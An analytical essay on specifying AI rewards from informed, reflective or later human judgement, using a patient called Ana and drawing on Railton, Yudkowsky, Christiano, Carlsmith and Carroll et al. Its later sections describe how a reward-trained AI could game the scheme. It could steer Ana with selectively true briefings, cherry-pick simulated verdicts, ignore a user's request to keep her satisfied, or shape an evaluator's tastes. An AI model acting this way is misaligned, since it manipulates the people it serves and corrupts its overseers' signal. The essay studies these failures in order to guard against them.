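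Railton had anticipated part of the worry. We can often say how a small change in belief would change a desire, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A large change in belief is a series of small ones, so perhaps we can extend the prediction step by step until we reach A+. He admitted that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the result, and called that "a big 'if'". He also replied that as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well, so fixing all of someone's beliefs might fix most of their desires. If several sets of wants still came out equally good, he accepted that the person has more than one best option.

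That last answer is fine for a philosopher, but an AI that earns a reward can exploit it. If two ways of informing Ana lead to different verdicts and neither is more correct, the AI can use whichever earns more reward.

### Separating what people value from how they err

A designer who doesn't want to brief Ana could try to work out her informed preferences from her behaviour. The designer would then have to decide which of her choices are mistakes and correct for them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone cannot determine which choices are mistakes.

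They describe a person by two things: a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and biases. The resulting behaviour is a policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy $\pi$ and wants to recover the reward function $R$. But for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour.

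Suppose Ana has a choice between TREAT and WAIT and always picks WAIT. TREAT is slightly worse for her this week and much better over the year. At least four explanations fit her choice:

| What Ana values | How she chooses | Better option by her own values |
|---|---|---|
| Little suffering over the year | Looks only one week ahead | TREAT |
| An easy week | Without error | WAIT |
| As much suffering as possible | Without error | WAIT |
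| Nothing | Out of habit | Neither |

More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. An AI that doesn't know the person's reward function can also do very badly. Its regret is the gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards, which implies that whatever the AI does, some reward function compatible with the evidence makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

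Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest, and it seems simpler to suppose that Ana is impatient than that she longs to suffer. The surprising part of the paper is that simplicity doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of Ana's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. Three absurd explanations contain almost nothing else:

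- She values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and does it perfectly.
- She values doing anything except what she does, and gets it wrong every time.

A program for any of these explanations needs only the policy and a few extra instructions, so each is about as short as an explanation can be. A reasonable explanation also has a reversed version that predicts the same behaviour. If we reverse all of Ana's values and also the way her planner responds to values, the two changes cancel out, and the program grows by little more than two minus signs.

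These results hold for any programming language that can express such simple operations briefly, which seems a mild condition. The paper conjectures that the reasonable explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, and supports this with evidence about how much detail a true account of human bias needs. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to reproduce such differences.

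So the designer must add assumptions about what people value or how they err, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They don't think the situation is hopeless, because people often agree when they judge each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some such assumptions.

The most common assumption in machine learning is that people are noisily rational. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, known as Boltzmann rationality:

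$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The probability of a choice $c$ rises with its expected utility $U$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When $\beta$ is zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows, the person comes closer to always choosing the better option. Suppose Ana's utility is minus her suffering over the year and $\beta$ is 0.05. TREAT is then about 33 times as likely as WAIT, so she should pick WAIT about 3% of the time. An AI that relies on this formula can treat an occasional WAIT as an error, but if she picks WAIT every time, it will conclude that she prefers it, even if she is making the same mistake each time.

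Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss several richer assumptions. A designer can list known biases, but the list may leave out an important one. An AI can try to learn the biases together with the preferences, but this brings back the original problem unless something limits the errors it considers. They favour resource rationality, the assumption that people make reasonable use of limited time, memory and attention. On that assumption, Ana is much more likely to be avoiding treatment because she never had time to read about it than because she wants to suffer. This is a sensible way to exclude absurd explanations, but an AI that relies on it could still misjudge a patient who has thought carefully and does care more about the coming week.

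Asking Ana to sort her own values from her own mistakes doesn't fully avoid the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1983 survey research by Schuman and Ludwig in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions.

### Rewarding the means as if they were the end

Even with perfect information about Ana's choices, it can be unclear whether she wants something for its own sake or for what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) introduces this problem with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream.

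The paper's main example shows that a mix-up of this kind can go very badly, even though an AI that values vegetables for their own sake will at least serve healthy meals. The example has three states: the common state, with a reward of 0; the means, with a reward of -1; and the end, with a large reward, $M$. At each step in the common state, the AI can try to move on, but succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the means it can either stay or go on to the end, and after reaching the end it returns to the common state.

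If $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full round lasts 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. The round earns a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best the AI can do. If the proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 1 instead of -1, a full round earns 21 proxy points, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the means forever earns 1 per step. The AI that maximizes the proxy therefore stays at the means, where its true reward is -1 per step, the worst possible result.

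Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard way of learning rewards can produce this kind of proxy. People choose between pairs of short episodes, much as they choose between pairs of responses in RLHF, and the method assumes that they compare only the rewards within each episode. But people may also consider what the last state is likely to lead to. If they do, and each episode is a single step, with enough data the method learns how promising each state is instead of how good it is in itself. With longer episodes, it learns a mixture of the two. In the three-state example, even a slight mixture leads to the worst result if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

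The people in this model are fully informed and judge correctly how promising each state is, yet the AI still ends up doing the worst thing it could do. Informing Ana would therefore not solve this problem. She would approve of each unpleasant treatment session because it leads to recovery, and an AI rewarded for approved sessions might keep her in treatment indefinitely. The same could happen with Lonnie-Plus's advice to drink clear liquids, which is also about a means to an end. Railton distinguishes things that are good for a person in themselves from things that are good because of something else, but a single number for each step loses this distinction.

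The theorem about slight mixtures covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where the most rewarding states are hard to return to and some useful but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. Long courses of medical treatment seem to fit that description fairly well. A designer could reduce the risk by asking informed Ana to judge the whole year instead of each session.

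### Who briefs Ana

Suppose the reward is Ana's verdict on an option, from 0 to 10, after a briefing. A balanced briefing covers the pain, the treatment, the masking drug and the likely course of the year. A second briefing is also entirely true, but spends most of its time on the complications of treatment. The numbers are again invented:

| Option | Verdict after the balanced briefing | Verdict after the briefing on complications | Suffering over the year |
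|---|---|---|---|
| TREAT | 9 | 4 | 20 |
| MASK | 3 | 7 | 60 |
| RECONCILE | 1 | – | 80 |
| WAIT | 1 | – | 90 |

Whoever selects the facts Ana sees can determine whether TREAT or MASK wins without lying to her, since every sentence of the second briefing is true. If her scores changed linearly from one column to the other as the emphasis shifted, MASK would overtake TREAT two thirds of the way along, where both would score about 5.7.

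An AI with this reward would not necessarily mislead her. If it controls both the briefing and the action, its best result in the table is the balanced briefing followed by TREAT, which earns 9. But it has an incentive to mislead her once treatment is a little harder to deliver. Suppose treatment goes ahead only 70% of the time, because appointments fall through, and Ana otherwise ends up with WAIT. The balanced briefing followed by an attempt to treat her then earns an average of $0.7 \times 9 + 0.3 \times 1 = 6.6$, while the briefing on complications followed by MASK earns 7. The AI does better by steering her to the drug, although attempting treatment would leave her with an average of $0.7 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 90 = 41$ points of suffering instead of 60. A stronger AI could also search many more true briefings and might find one that raises MASK above 9.

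This is judge influence, and the obvious remedy is for the designers to choose the briefing in advance instead of leaving it to the AI. If they choose the balanced briefing, attempting treatment earns 6.6 and MASK earns 3, so the AI attempts treatment. But the designers then have to decide what counts as balanced. Including every fact wouldn't settle this, because the briefing would still need an order and an emphasis. They could instead use both briefings and score each option by its lower verdict. If treatment is certain to go ahead, this gives TREAT 4 and MASK 3, but adding a gloomier briefing about treatment could reverse that ranking.

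The standard for the briefing can't come from Ana's own preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that preferences are a poor final target for AI, since people construct them from reasons and values, and they change over time and conflict across contexts. Correcting someone's factual mistakes would address only part of this problem. They propose aligning an assistant with standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. Medicine already has such standards for what a doctor should tell a patient before treatment. If the AI has to follow them, informed preferences can still usefully guide it within limits that other people have set.

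A reward based on informed preference is harder to tamper with than one based on a camera, unless it comes from a model that predicts Ana's verdict from records the AI can alter. Predicting her verdict also introduces estimation error, because the prediction depends on assumptions about which of her past choices were mistakes. Actually briefing her removes much of this guesswork, but the briefing can change more than what she knows. Railton himself noted this "measurement problem", in which giving people the information may disturb the interests we want to observe. For example, a frightening account of complications might leave Ana more anxious about medicine in general than the facts justify.

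Informed preference works well as a standard in Ana's case because she wants less pain and has the facts wrong. It works less well for people whose problem is what they want. Railton accepts that some people might have objective interests in things we find repulsive, and says we should criticize those interests as immoral instead of denying that they are good for the person. An empathic reward based on informed preferences would still serve those interests.

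RECONCILE shows the limit of this protection. The AI tells Ana that her pain is normal, which is false, and a good briefing would correct that. It also tells her that the pain is not worth treating. If the AI persuaded her of this by changing how much she cares about her own comfort, no fact in the briefing would contradict it. Railton's adviser starts out as the actual person, so if RECONCILE succeeded, the adviser would start out as an Ana who no longer minds the pain.

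## What people would endorse on reflection

A briefing can correct Ana's beliefs about her pain. Endorsement on reflection goes further, because thinking things over may also change her values. For instance, she might notice that she stopped minding the pain only after the AI had spent months telling her not to mind it, and come to distrust the change.

Designers have to specify the process of reflection, because the same person can end up with different values after an hour alone than after a year of argument with friends. They have to decide whom she talks to, what she reads, how long she takes and when she stops. The phrase "endorse on reflection" doesn't specify any of this, though it is now used well beyond philosophy, including in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The endorsement is also hypothetical, unlike the approval someone gives after living through the result.

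### Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition

The best-known attempt to describe such a process is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed it as the first goal for a superintelligent AI. The essay starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that in a sense Fred wants box B, and calls this Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision.

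So far this is just informed preference. But suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone asks him what the code of a superintelligent AI should look like. He would need years of education and have to answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different possible Freds would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of those Freds as himself.

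Yudkowsky's definition therefore describes what people would wish under four changes:

| Clause | What changes | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| "knew more" | Beliefs | Fred learns which box holds the diamond |
| "thought faster" | Time and skill in reasoning | After another week's thought, someone finds a much simpler way to reach a banana |
| "were more the people we wished we were" | Desires the person would rather not have | Fred gives up his wish to kill Steve |
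| "had grown up farther together" | The influence of other people | Nobody develops alone in a padded cell |

The third clause is the clearest departure from informed preference. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but says it is because Steve hurts people, a reason he made up afterwards. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition, because Fred himself wishes to be a better man.

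Under the rest of the definition, the AI should act where people's possible lines of development converge and where their wishes agree. It should count only the desires people would want it to count, and the procedure may rewrite itself if people would want that too. For a single patient, the conditions about agreement between people don't apply, but convergence still matters because one person can develop in several directions.

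Yudkowsky has three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. As all three grow, the AI should become reluctant to do things on the person's behalf, but it should still listen to objections. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for some incomprehensible reason, that is a poor reason to fill the world with cheesecake but a decent reason not to destroy the cheesecake that already exists. If the result is too chaotic, the AI should stop and call a programmer.

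This caution would help Ana, because her objection, on reflection, to RECONCILE would count for more than her approval. Later in the essay, however, Yudkowsky moved the rules about agreement and influence out of the core design because they might make the programmers' early mistakes too hard to undo.

Yudkowsky was also unsure whether anyone should check the outcome before the AI acts on it. One option was a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted future and answer yes or no. But someone from 1800 would have been appalled by parts of the America of 2000, including some of its moral progress, so a veto held by someone today could block real improvements. Yudkowsky was much stricter about friends. He thought people are bad at extrapolating each other's volition and too fond of meddling, so if someone has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should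 accept their decision. He thought different precautions apply to an AI, but the rule for friends seems safer for a system whose training may reward it for getting a person's volition wrong.

An empathic reward can be gamed because one model predicts what Ana would endorse and another system trains to score well on that prediction. Yudkowsky's design arguably leaves nothing to game, because the extrapolation itself makes the decisions. In an email of June 2004, he denied that the collective volition is an external thing that a separate AI tries to satisfy. If the AI works, setting it in motion puts an approximation of that volition into effect. The approximation could still be a bad one.

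### A person in a sealed room

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to turn the idea into a precise definition. Indirect normativity is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way of finding out what is good instead of a description of the good. Christiano's construction has three steps:

1. Take detailed recordings of a person's brain, and define a mathematical model of the person by searching for one that explains the recordings.
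2. Imagine this person in an environment with unlimited computing power, where they can think for as long as they need.
3. Let the person's deliberation end in a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

Christiano's later essay *Indirect decision theory* gives a shorter version, in which the value of a world is how good he would judge it to be after idealized reflection. He claimed that the 2012 construction was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate solution.

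Nobody could run this deliberation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about the proposal, compares it to defining a number as the count of primes below $2^{2^{100}}$, which is easy to write down and very hard to calculate. The AI would have to rely on good guesses. Christiano argued that this might be enough, because people can already tell that the imagined person would condemn torture, and an AI that reasons as well as people do could also tell.

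An objection in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion in which Christiano took part, shows that this argument relies on the AI being able to learn from the brain recordings. If the designers replaced the recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies the data but from which nobody can feasibly recover it, the definition would still pick out the same person and the same final number. But the AI could no longer work out from the definition that torture is bad. It would have to learn this some other way, such as by watching or asking real people, whom it can influence.

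The same discussion raised the worry that the AI might steer the imagined person towards a number that is easy to make large. One answer was to imagine the person deliberating in a sealed room, with no input from the AI, so that the AI has nobody to persuade. This is a much stronger defence against influence on the judge than anything in a briefing. It is incomplete because somebody must still judge when the AI can safely be let in. Christiano expected the person to do this once they were powerful enough, since this is how they would control the AI.

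Participants also suggested that years of isolation in the sealed room might drive someone mad, or that a person with unlimited computing power might pursue private pleasures and never answer the question. Christiano replied that the person could make the place extremely pleasant and create a community to work with. Another participant doubted that one person could build such a community while keeping everyone's values, including their own, from drifting. Christiano added that anyone in the room would soon realize they were hypothetical, and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter.

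He later gave a related reason for revising the construction: imagined people so unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions. In his newer version, the AI predicts the judgements of people living in the real world under an AI's protection. Their situation is more ordinary, but the AI shapes their world, so the design needs a separate safeguard against manipulation.

### Choosing the evaluator

The DR-MDP, the model in which the AI can change how a person evaluates things, has a simple counterpart to these proposals. Carroll and colleagues call it privileged reward, and list coherent extrapolated volition as an example:

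$$U_{\text{PR}} = R_{\theta^*}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta^*}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta^*}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the one cognitive state the designers trust, and they use it to score every step, whatever state the person is in at the time. If $\theta^*$ is Bob's natural state, the AI leaves him alone, but if it is his changed state, the AI shows him conspiracy content at every step.

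The formula is therefore only as good as the choice of $\theta^*$. Carroll and colleagues say the objective is fine if the chosen evaluator leads to good behaviour, but that choosing one is hard in complex settings and requires the designers to take a moral position. The designers could set $\theta^*$ to the state Ana would reach at the end of the reflection process, but then they would have to choose the process.

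Even a well-chosen evaluator doesn't stop the AI from changing the person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate it once he lived as a poet. If the designers trust the values he started with, the AI should make him a poet and keep him one, even though he will no longer hold those values.

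### Why idealize at all

David Enoch asked in 2005 what justifies preferring an idealized person's judgement. When we want to know the time, we trust someone with a clear view of an accurate clock, because their judgement tracks a fact that doesn't depend on them. But many philosophers who define a person's good as what she would endorse on reflection deny that any such independent fact exists. On that view, it is unclear why Ana's judgement when she is calm and well-read should override her judgement when she is tired.

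One reason to defer to what people would endorse on reflection is that reflection removes mistakes by their own standards, as when Fred learns where the diamond is. But this covers only mistakes about means, and leaves out most of what reflection adds to informed preference. A better reason is that someone who knows everything relevant has nothing left to discover, so it is natural to stop at her verdict. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined theories of this kind in 2021, has some sympathy with this view. But he points out that if no fact determines what a person should want for its own sake, learning all the facts won't resolve a conflict between two things she wants.

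A designer could also reject the assumption that there is nothing for reflective verdicts to track. If Ana's suffering matters whatever she thinks of it, her reflective verdict could be useful evidence about that suffering, just as a careful observer's report is useful evidence about the time. This answers Enoch well, but it makes endorsement a proxy for suffering, which becomes the real standard.

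Carlsmith had treated idealization as roughly his best guess about what makes things valuable, but came to see three problems with it. The first is circularity. If Ana's present self chooses the process of reflection, she may be torn about which to use, and she may choose badly with nothing further to correct her. If her idealized self chooses it, we need to know how to idealize her before we can ask. This is like saying that the best voting system is the one that the best voting system would select. It also doesn't help much if a process leads people to approve of it, since someone could brainwash a person into wanting only to make paperclips and leave them convinced that they now saw the truth.

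In reply, Christiano proposes moving in small steps, each of which the person approves before taking it, starting with obvious improvements such as removing urgent dangers. Carlsmith finds this reasonable. It also suits Ana's case, since almost any version of her would agree that she should sleep properly and get a second opinion before deciding. Christiano concedes that the method stops working after a few such steps, once the obvious problems are gone and people disagree about what an improvement is.

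Indeterminacy is the worry that there are several equally good processes of reflection that lead to different values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or plain errors of logic but reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel might call its effect brainwashing, but would call it insight after reading it. If the ideal process includes all relevant reading, it is unclear whether it includes this novel, or whether the order of the books matters.

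Carlsmith observes that a person's possible ideal selves might disagree about many things and still agree that torturing cats would be a mistake. Yudkowsky relies on a similar idea when he later summarizes his own proposal in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He says the AI should "superpose the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species", meaning the stable views people might reach by thinking things through, and follow whatever has the most coherent support among them. This works well for ruling out things that nearly every version of a person would reject, but it helps less when the versions disagree about the decision at hand.

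The last problem is that theories of idealization tend to treat people as passive, as if their true values already existed and only had to be worked out. Carlsmith thinks that people partly create their values by choosing, and that no hypothetical self can do this for them. When a friend was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow such a self. On this view, idealized selves are advisers, and the actual person decides how much weight to give their advice.

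Yudkowsky's proposal partly answers this criticism, because under it the AI should leave options open where people's development depends on decisions they have not yet made. The criticism is harder to answer for a reward, which must assign a number to each action whether or not Ana has made up her mind. The designers could give the same reward to any options on which her possible selves disagree, and let the actual Ana choose between them. That would respect her decision, but the AI would have no incentive to steer her away from the worse option.

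### Ana after a year of talking

Suppose Ana could spend a year thinking about her condition in either of two ways. In one she talks regularly with physicians, and in the other with teachers of acceptance, who help people live with pain without fighting it. Both groups are honest and give her the same facts. At the end she scores two of the options from 0 to 10, with invented numbers as before:

| Option | Verdict after a year with physicians | Verdict after a year with teachers | Suffering over the year |
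|---|---|---|---|
| TREAT | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| RECONCILE | 2 | 8 | 80 |

A better briefing can't settle this, because neither Ana is missing any facts. Averaging their scores gives TREAT 7 and RECONCILE 5, but equal weighting is also a choice, and the verdicts don't determine what the weights should be. If the physicians' process has weight $p$, TREAT scores $5 + 4p$ and RECONCILE scores $8 - 6p$, so RECONCILE scores higher whenever $p$ is below 0.3.

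Letting Ana choose the process herself is appealing, but her choice may reflect whom she happened to meet first or what the AI has already told her. The designers could instead favour the physicians because her condition is treatable. That seems right for Ana, but the teachers might well be better guides for someone with incurable pain.

The strongest objection to the teachers in Ana's case is that their process barely reduces her suffering. RECONCILE leaves her with 80 points of suffering, only 10 fewer than doing nothing. If acceptance had brought her suffering down to 25, her verdict of 8 would be hard to dismiss. But anyone who decides the matter this way is judging the process by how much Ana suffers and no longer treats her endorsement as the final standard.

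Carlsmith discusses a test that doesn't rely on any such outside standard. If a method of persuasion would have worked for any conclusion, its success is suspicious. We could ask whether the same teachers would have reconciled Ana to leaving a broken leg unset. If so, her approval is better evidence about their skill than about her pain. The test is useful but far from decisive. People grow attached to whatever town they grow up in, and few would call that manipulation. Some bad arguments would also pass the test because they are persuasive for only one conclusion.

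### Telling reflection from noise

All this assumes that Ana has a stable verdict at the end of the year. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) tested how stable moral preferences are over about two weeks in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank before diagnosis and whether they had committed violent crimes.

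The researchers analysed the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not remember them. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were least consistent when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced.

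The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the correlation was weak (-0.12). This instability made people harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more mistakes about every group.

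An AI designed to follow people's considered views has to determine which of these changes to respect. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide, or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case the later ones are. Both explanations predict the same choices, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask people for their reasons as well as observing their choices.

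The study did not give people arguments or ask them to reconsider, so it shows how much moral judgements change without any organized reflection. A change in Ana's verdict could therefore be ordinary variation. If she departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, asking her five times and taking the majority would reduce the chance of misstating her usual view to about 6%, provided the departures are independent of each other. Repeating the question can't show whether a lasting change came from insight or from skilled persuasion. Her reasons might show this, but an AI that talks with her every day can also supply her with reasons.

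### When the AI has a hand in the process

If Ana spends a real year reflecting and goes untreated until she reaches a verdict, she suffers the 90 points that WAIT would have given her. The designers would therefore be tempted to simulate the year, using a model of Ana that talks with models of physicians or teachers. The reward would then be based on a prediction of what she would say.

Suppose each simulated year ends with a verdict that has a typical random error of one point and is capped at 10. If the AI runs 1,000 simulated years with physicians, about 159 will end with a 10 for TREAT. If it runs 1,000 with teachers, about 23 will end with a 10 for RECONCILE, even though the accurate score is 8. An AI that may submit its best result for each option can then report a tie and earn full reward by choosing whichever is easier to carry out. Averaging the simulated years instead would give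 scores of roughly 9 and 8. But it would not fix errors that all the simulations share, such as a model of Ana that gives in to confident speakers more easily than she does.

The AI doesn't need faulty simulations if it can choose the process. Given the numbers in the table, it would pick the physicians and TREAT, which earns 9, over the teachers and RECONCILE, which earns 8. That is the right result, but a teacher persuasive enough to raise RECONCILE to 9.5 would reverse it. An AI rewarded this way therefore has a reason to look for such a teacher.

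If the AI conducts the talks itself, it can become that teacher. Carroll and colleagues note that even ordinary RLHF may lead a language model to win approval by any means available, including flattering people, sounding authoritative and hiding information. A year of conversation gives it many more chances to do this than a single reply. It could repeat a weak argument on days when Ana is tired, or praise her whenever she sounds resigned. This is judge influence even if Ana feels she is thinking for herself in every conversation. As with the briefings, forbidding the AI to lie would not prevent it.

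Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, explains why the problem is so persistent. An AI that is learning values already has some, and these affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it tries to manipulate the learning process. For example, an AI that already earns reward for calm patients has a reason to prefer teachers who also reward calm. Armstrong shows that the manipulation problem can be fully solved when the AI works with probabilities over possible goals, but warns that this may be too restrictive for general agents.

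The simplest protection is not to let the AI make these decisions. A contributor to *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a discussion of research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argues that people should decide when and how AI joins their moral deliberation, instead of leaving this to competitive pressure. The contributor says every proposal they have seen for AI to replace the normal process seemed really bad. Ana and her doctor might therefore choose the people she talks to before the AI has information about which option will be easiest to deliver. The AI could still influence her outside those talks.

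Signal tampering is again less of a problem than with a camera, but a reflective judge still needs evidence of what each option did. ARC describes an AI that tampers with cameras so that they show happy people whatever is happening. If simulated Ana judges MASK from recordings of her own calm face, a year of careful thought will not protect her from being misled. Christiano's sealed room doesn't fix this by itself, because it protects the person's thinking but not the evidence.

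Reflection could also be the wrong standard, even with an honest process and a perfect prediction. Carlsmith accepts that theories of this kind allow for consistent people who want as much suffering as possible, or who don't care about agony in their own future. Social pressure is probably a more common problem. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* observes that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and on competition for status, and that some of these pressures make people want to lock in their views rather than reflect further. If Ana belonged to a community that admired silent endurance, she might endorse RECONCILE after any process she would agree to, and still suffer 80 points.

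## Judgement by a later self

A year from now, Ana's doctors can interview her about living with whatever the AI did, although nobody can interview the Ana who would emerge from ideal reflection. After that year, she will know things that no briefing could have taught her in advance, such as how bad the treatment felt and whether the pain came back.

Waiting a year for each reward would make training very slow, so some researchers use simulated hindsight instead. Waiting also creates a more basic problem, because the AI has a year to influence Ana's answer before the designers ask for it.

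### Final reward

In the language of DR-MDPs, Carroll and colleagues call this objective final reward:

$$U_{\text{FR}} = R_{\theta_H}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{\theta_H}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + \dots + R_{\theta_H}(s_{H-1}, a_{H-1}, s_H)$$

Here $\theta_H$ is the person's cognitive state after the AI's $H$ steps. This approach scores every step by the person's views in that final state, including steps that took place when they held other views. The argument for it is that people's wants and judgements generally become more refined over time.

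The weakness is that the AI helps to determine $\theta_H$. Suppose the AI takes only one step with Bob. Showing him conspiracy content earns 100, because the changed Bob gives the score and natural Bob's -100 is never counted. Leaving him alone earns 10, so the AI changes him at the first opportunity, whereas with real-time reward it needed three steps. Carroll and colleagues describe this as "carte blanche" for influence. They also consider ordinary RLHF similar to final reward, since people compare a model's replies after reading them.

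They tell a more everyday story about a woman called Alice. She has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. It therefore ignores her original request and supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, although the Alice who made the request might have been horrified.

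The story ends before we learn what happens to Alice's health. If she later becomes seriously ill, she may reverse her contented verdict, which she gave before seeing the most important consequences. The designers could ask her again in 20 years, but that would give the AI a reason to keep her content until then.

An AI can also change someone's judgement without talking to them. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a player who at first enjoys only delivering plates. The player comes to like whatever they do. Each onion they deliver moves their taste half of the remaining way towards caring only about onions, so three onions move it 87.5% of the way. A soup needs three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes onions can get more enjoyment from each soup. Under final reward, the robot therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the player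 gives up and delivers onions.

### Paternalism and later consent

Philosophers debated verdicts like these in the 1970s, when they asked whether one person may interfere with another for that person's own good. Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference whose main purpose is to protect or promote the other person's welfare. Such an act seems to violate a right, and Carter sought its justification in that person's actual consent, given before or after the interference. According to Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, Carter also counted a disposition to consent afterwards if asked or given a relevant piece of information. Gerald Dworkin had already suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child make a "wager" that the child will later see the wisdom of the restriction.

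The idea works well for John Stuart Mill's example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn them. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, argues that later consent explains why an officer may pull this person back. The person will agree once they learn about the bridge, which was unsafe before anyone interfered.

Appealing to later consent works much less well when the intervention itself produces that consent. Chwang imagines a mad scientist who brainwashes bystanders into agreeing afterwards to whatever the scientist did to them. Cult members do something similar to their children. Ordinary parents do too, though less alarmingly, since they impose restrictions and also teach the values by which their children will later judge those restrictions.

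Chwang's first reply is that brainwashing is a special case of people changing their minds, and that any sensible theory will give more weight to the opinion they held before the brainwashing. But young children may have no earlier opinion. For them, Chwang distinguishes between consent that a person reaches through their own reasoning and consent that bypasses it. Chwang admits to leaving this distinction "nebulous", but a designer would have to make it precise. RECONCILE is a hard case for the distinction because Ana thinks about the arguments the AI gives her, even though their conclusion is false.

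Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You can be glad it happened and still demand compensation. On Chwang's view, consenting afterwards means not minding what the other person did, and so giving up the right to complain about it.

Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, denies that later approval counts as consent. A theft is still a theft if the owner later approves of it, and a right would offer little protection if others could violate it and then see whether the owner minded. This seems correct about rights, but Ana's verdict could still be good evidence of whether she is better off. The designers have to decide which question they are asking her, since she might be glad to have stopped worrying and still think the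 AI had no right to talk her out of treatment.

### Being glad about a worse choice

A brainwashed person's later gladness is easy to discount because it is unreasonable. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) raises a harder case, in which people are later glad for good reasons and with accurate information, but still should have chosen differently.

Harman starts with a case where the reasoning works. Someone who can't decide between working on a paper and going to a film realizes that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, so she works. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason the same way, since she will love the child and will not wish she had waited. Harman holds that she should still wait, because her life will go much better if she does. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad about that too.

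The reasoning seems to rely on the principle that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and to be no worse informed or worse at judging by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because they always aim at the truth, which stays the same. Harman argues that the first principle fails because what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, and that changes.

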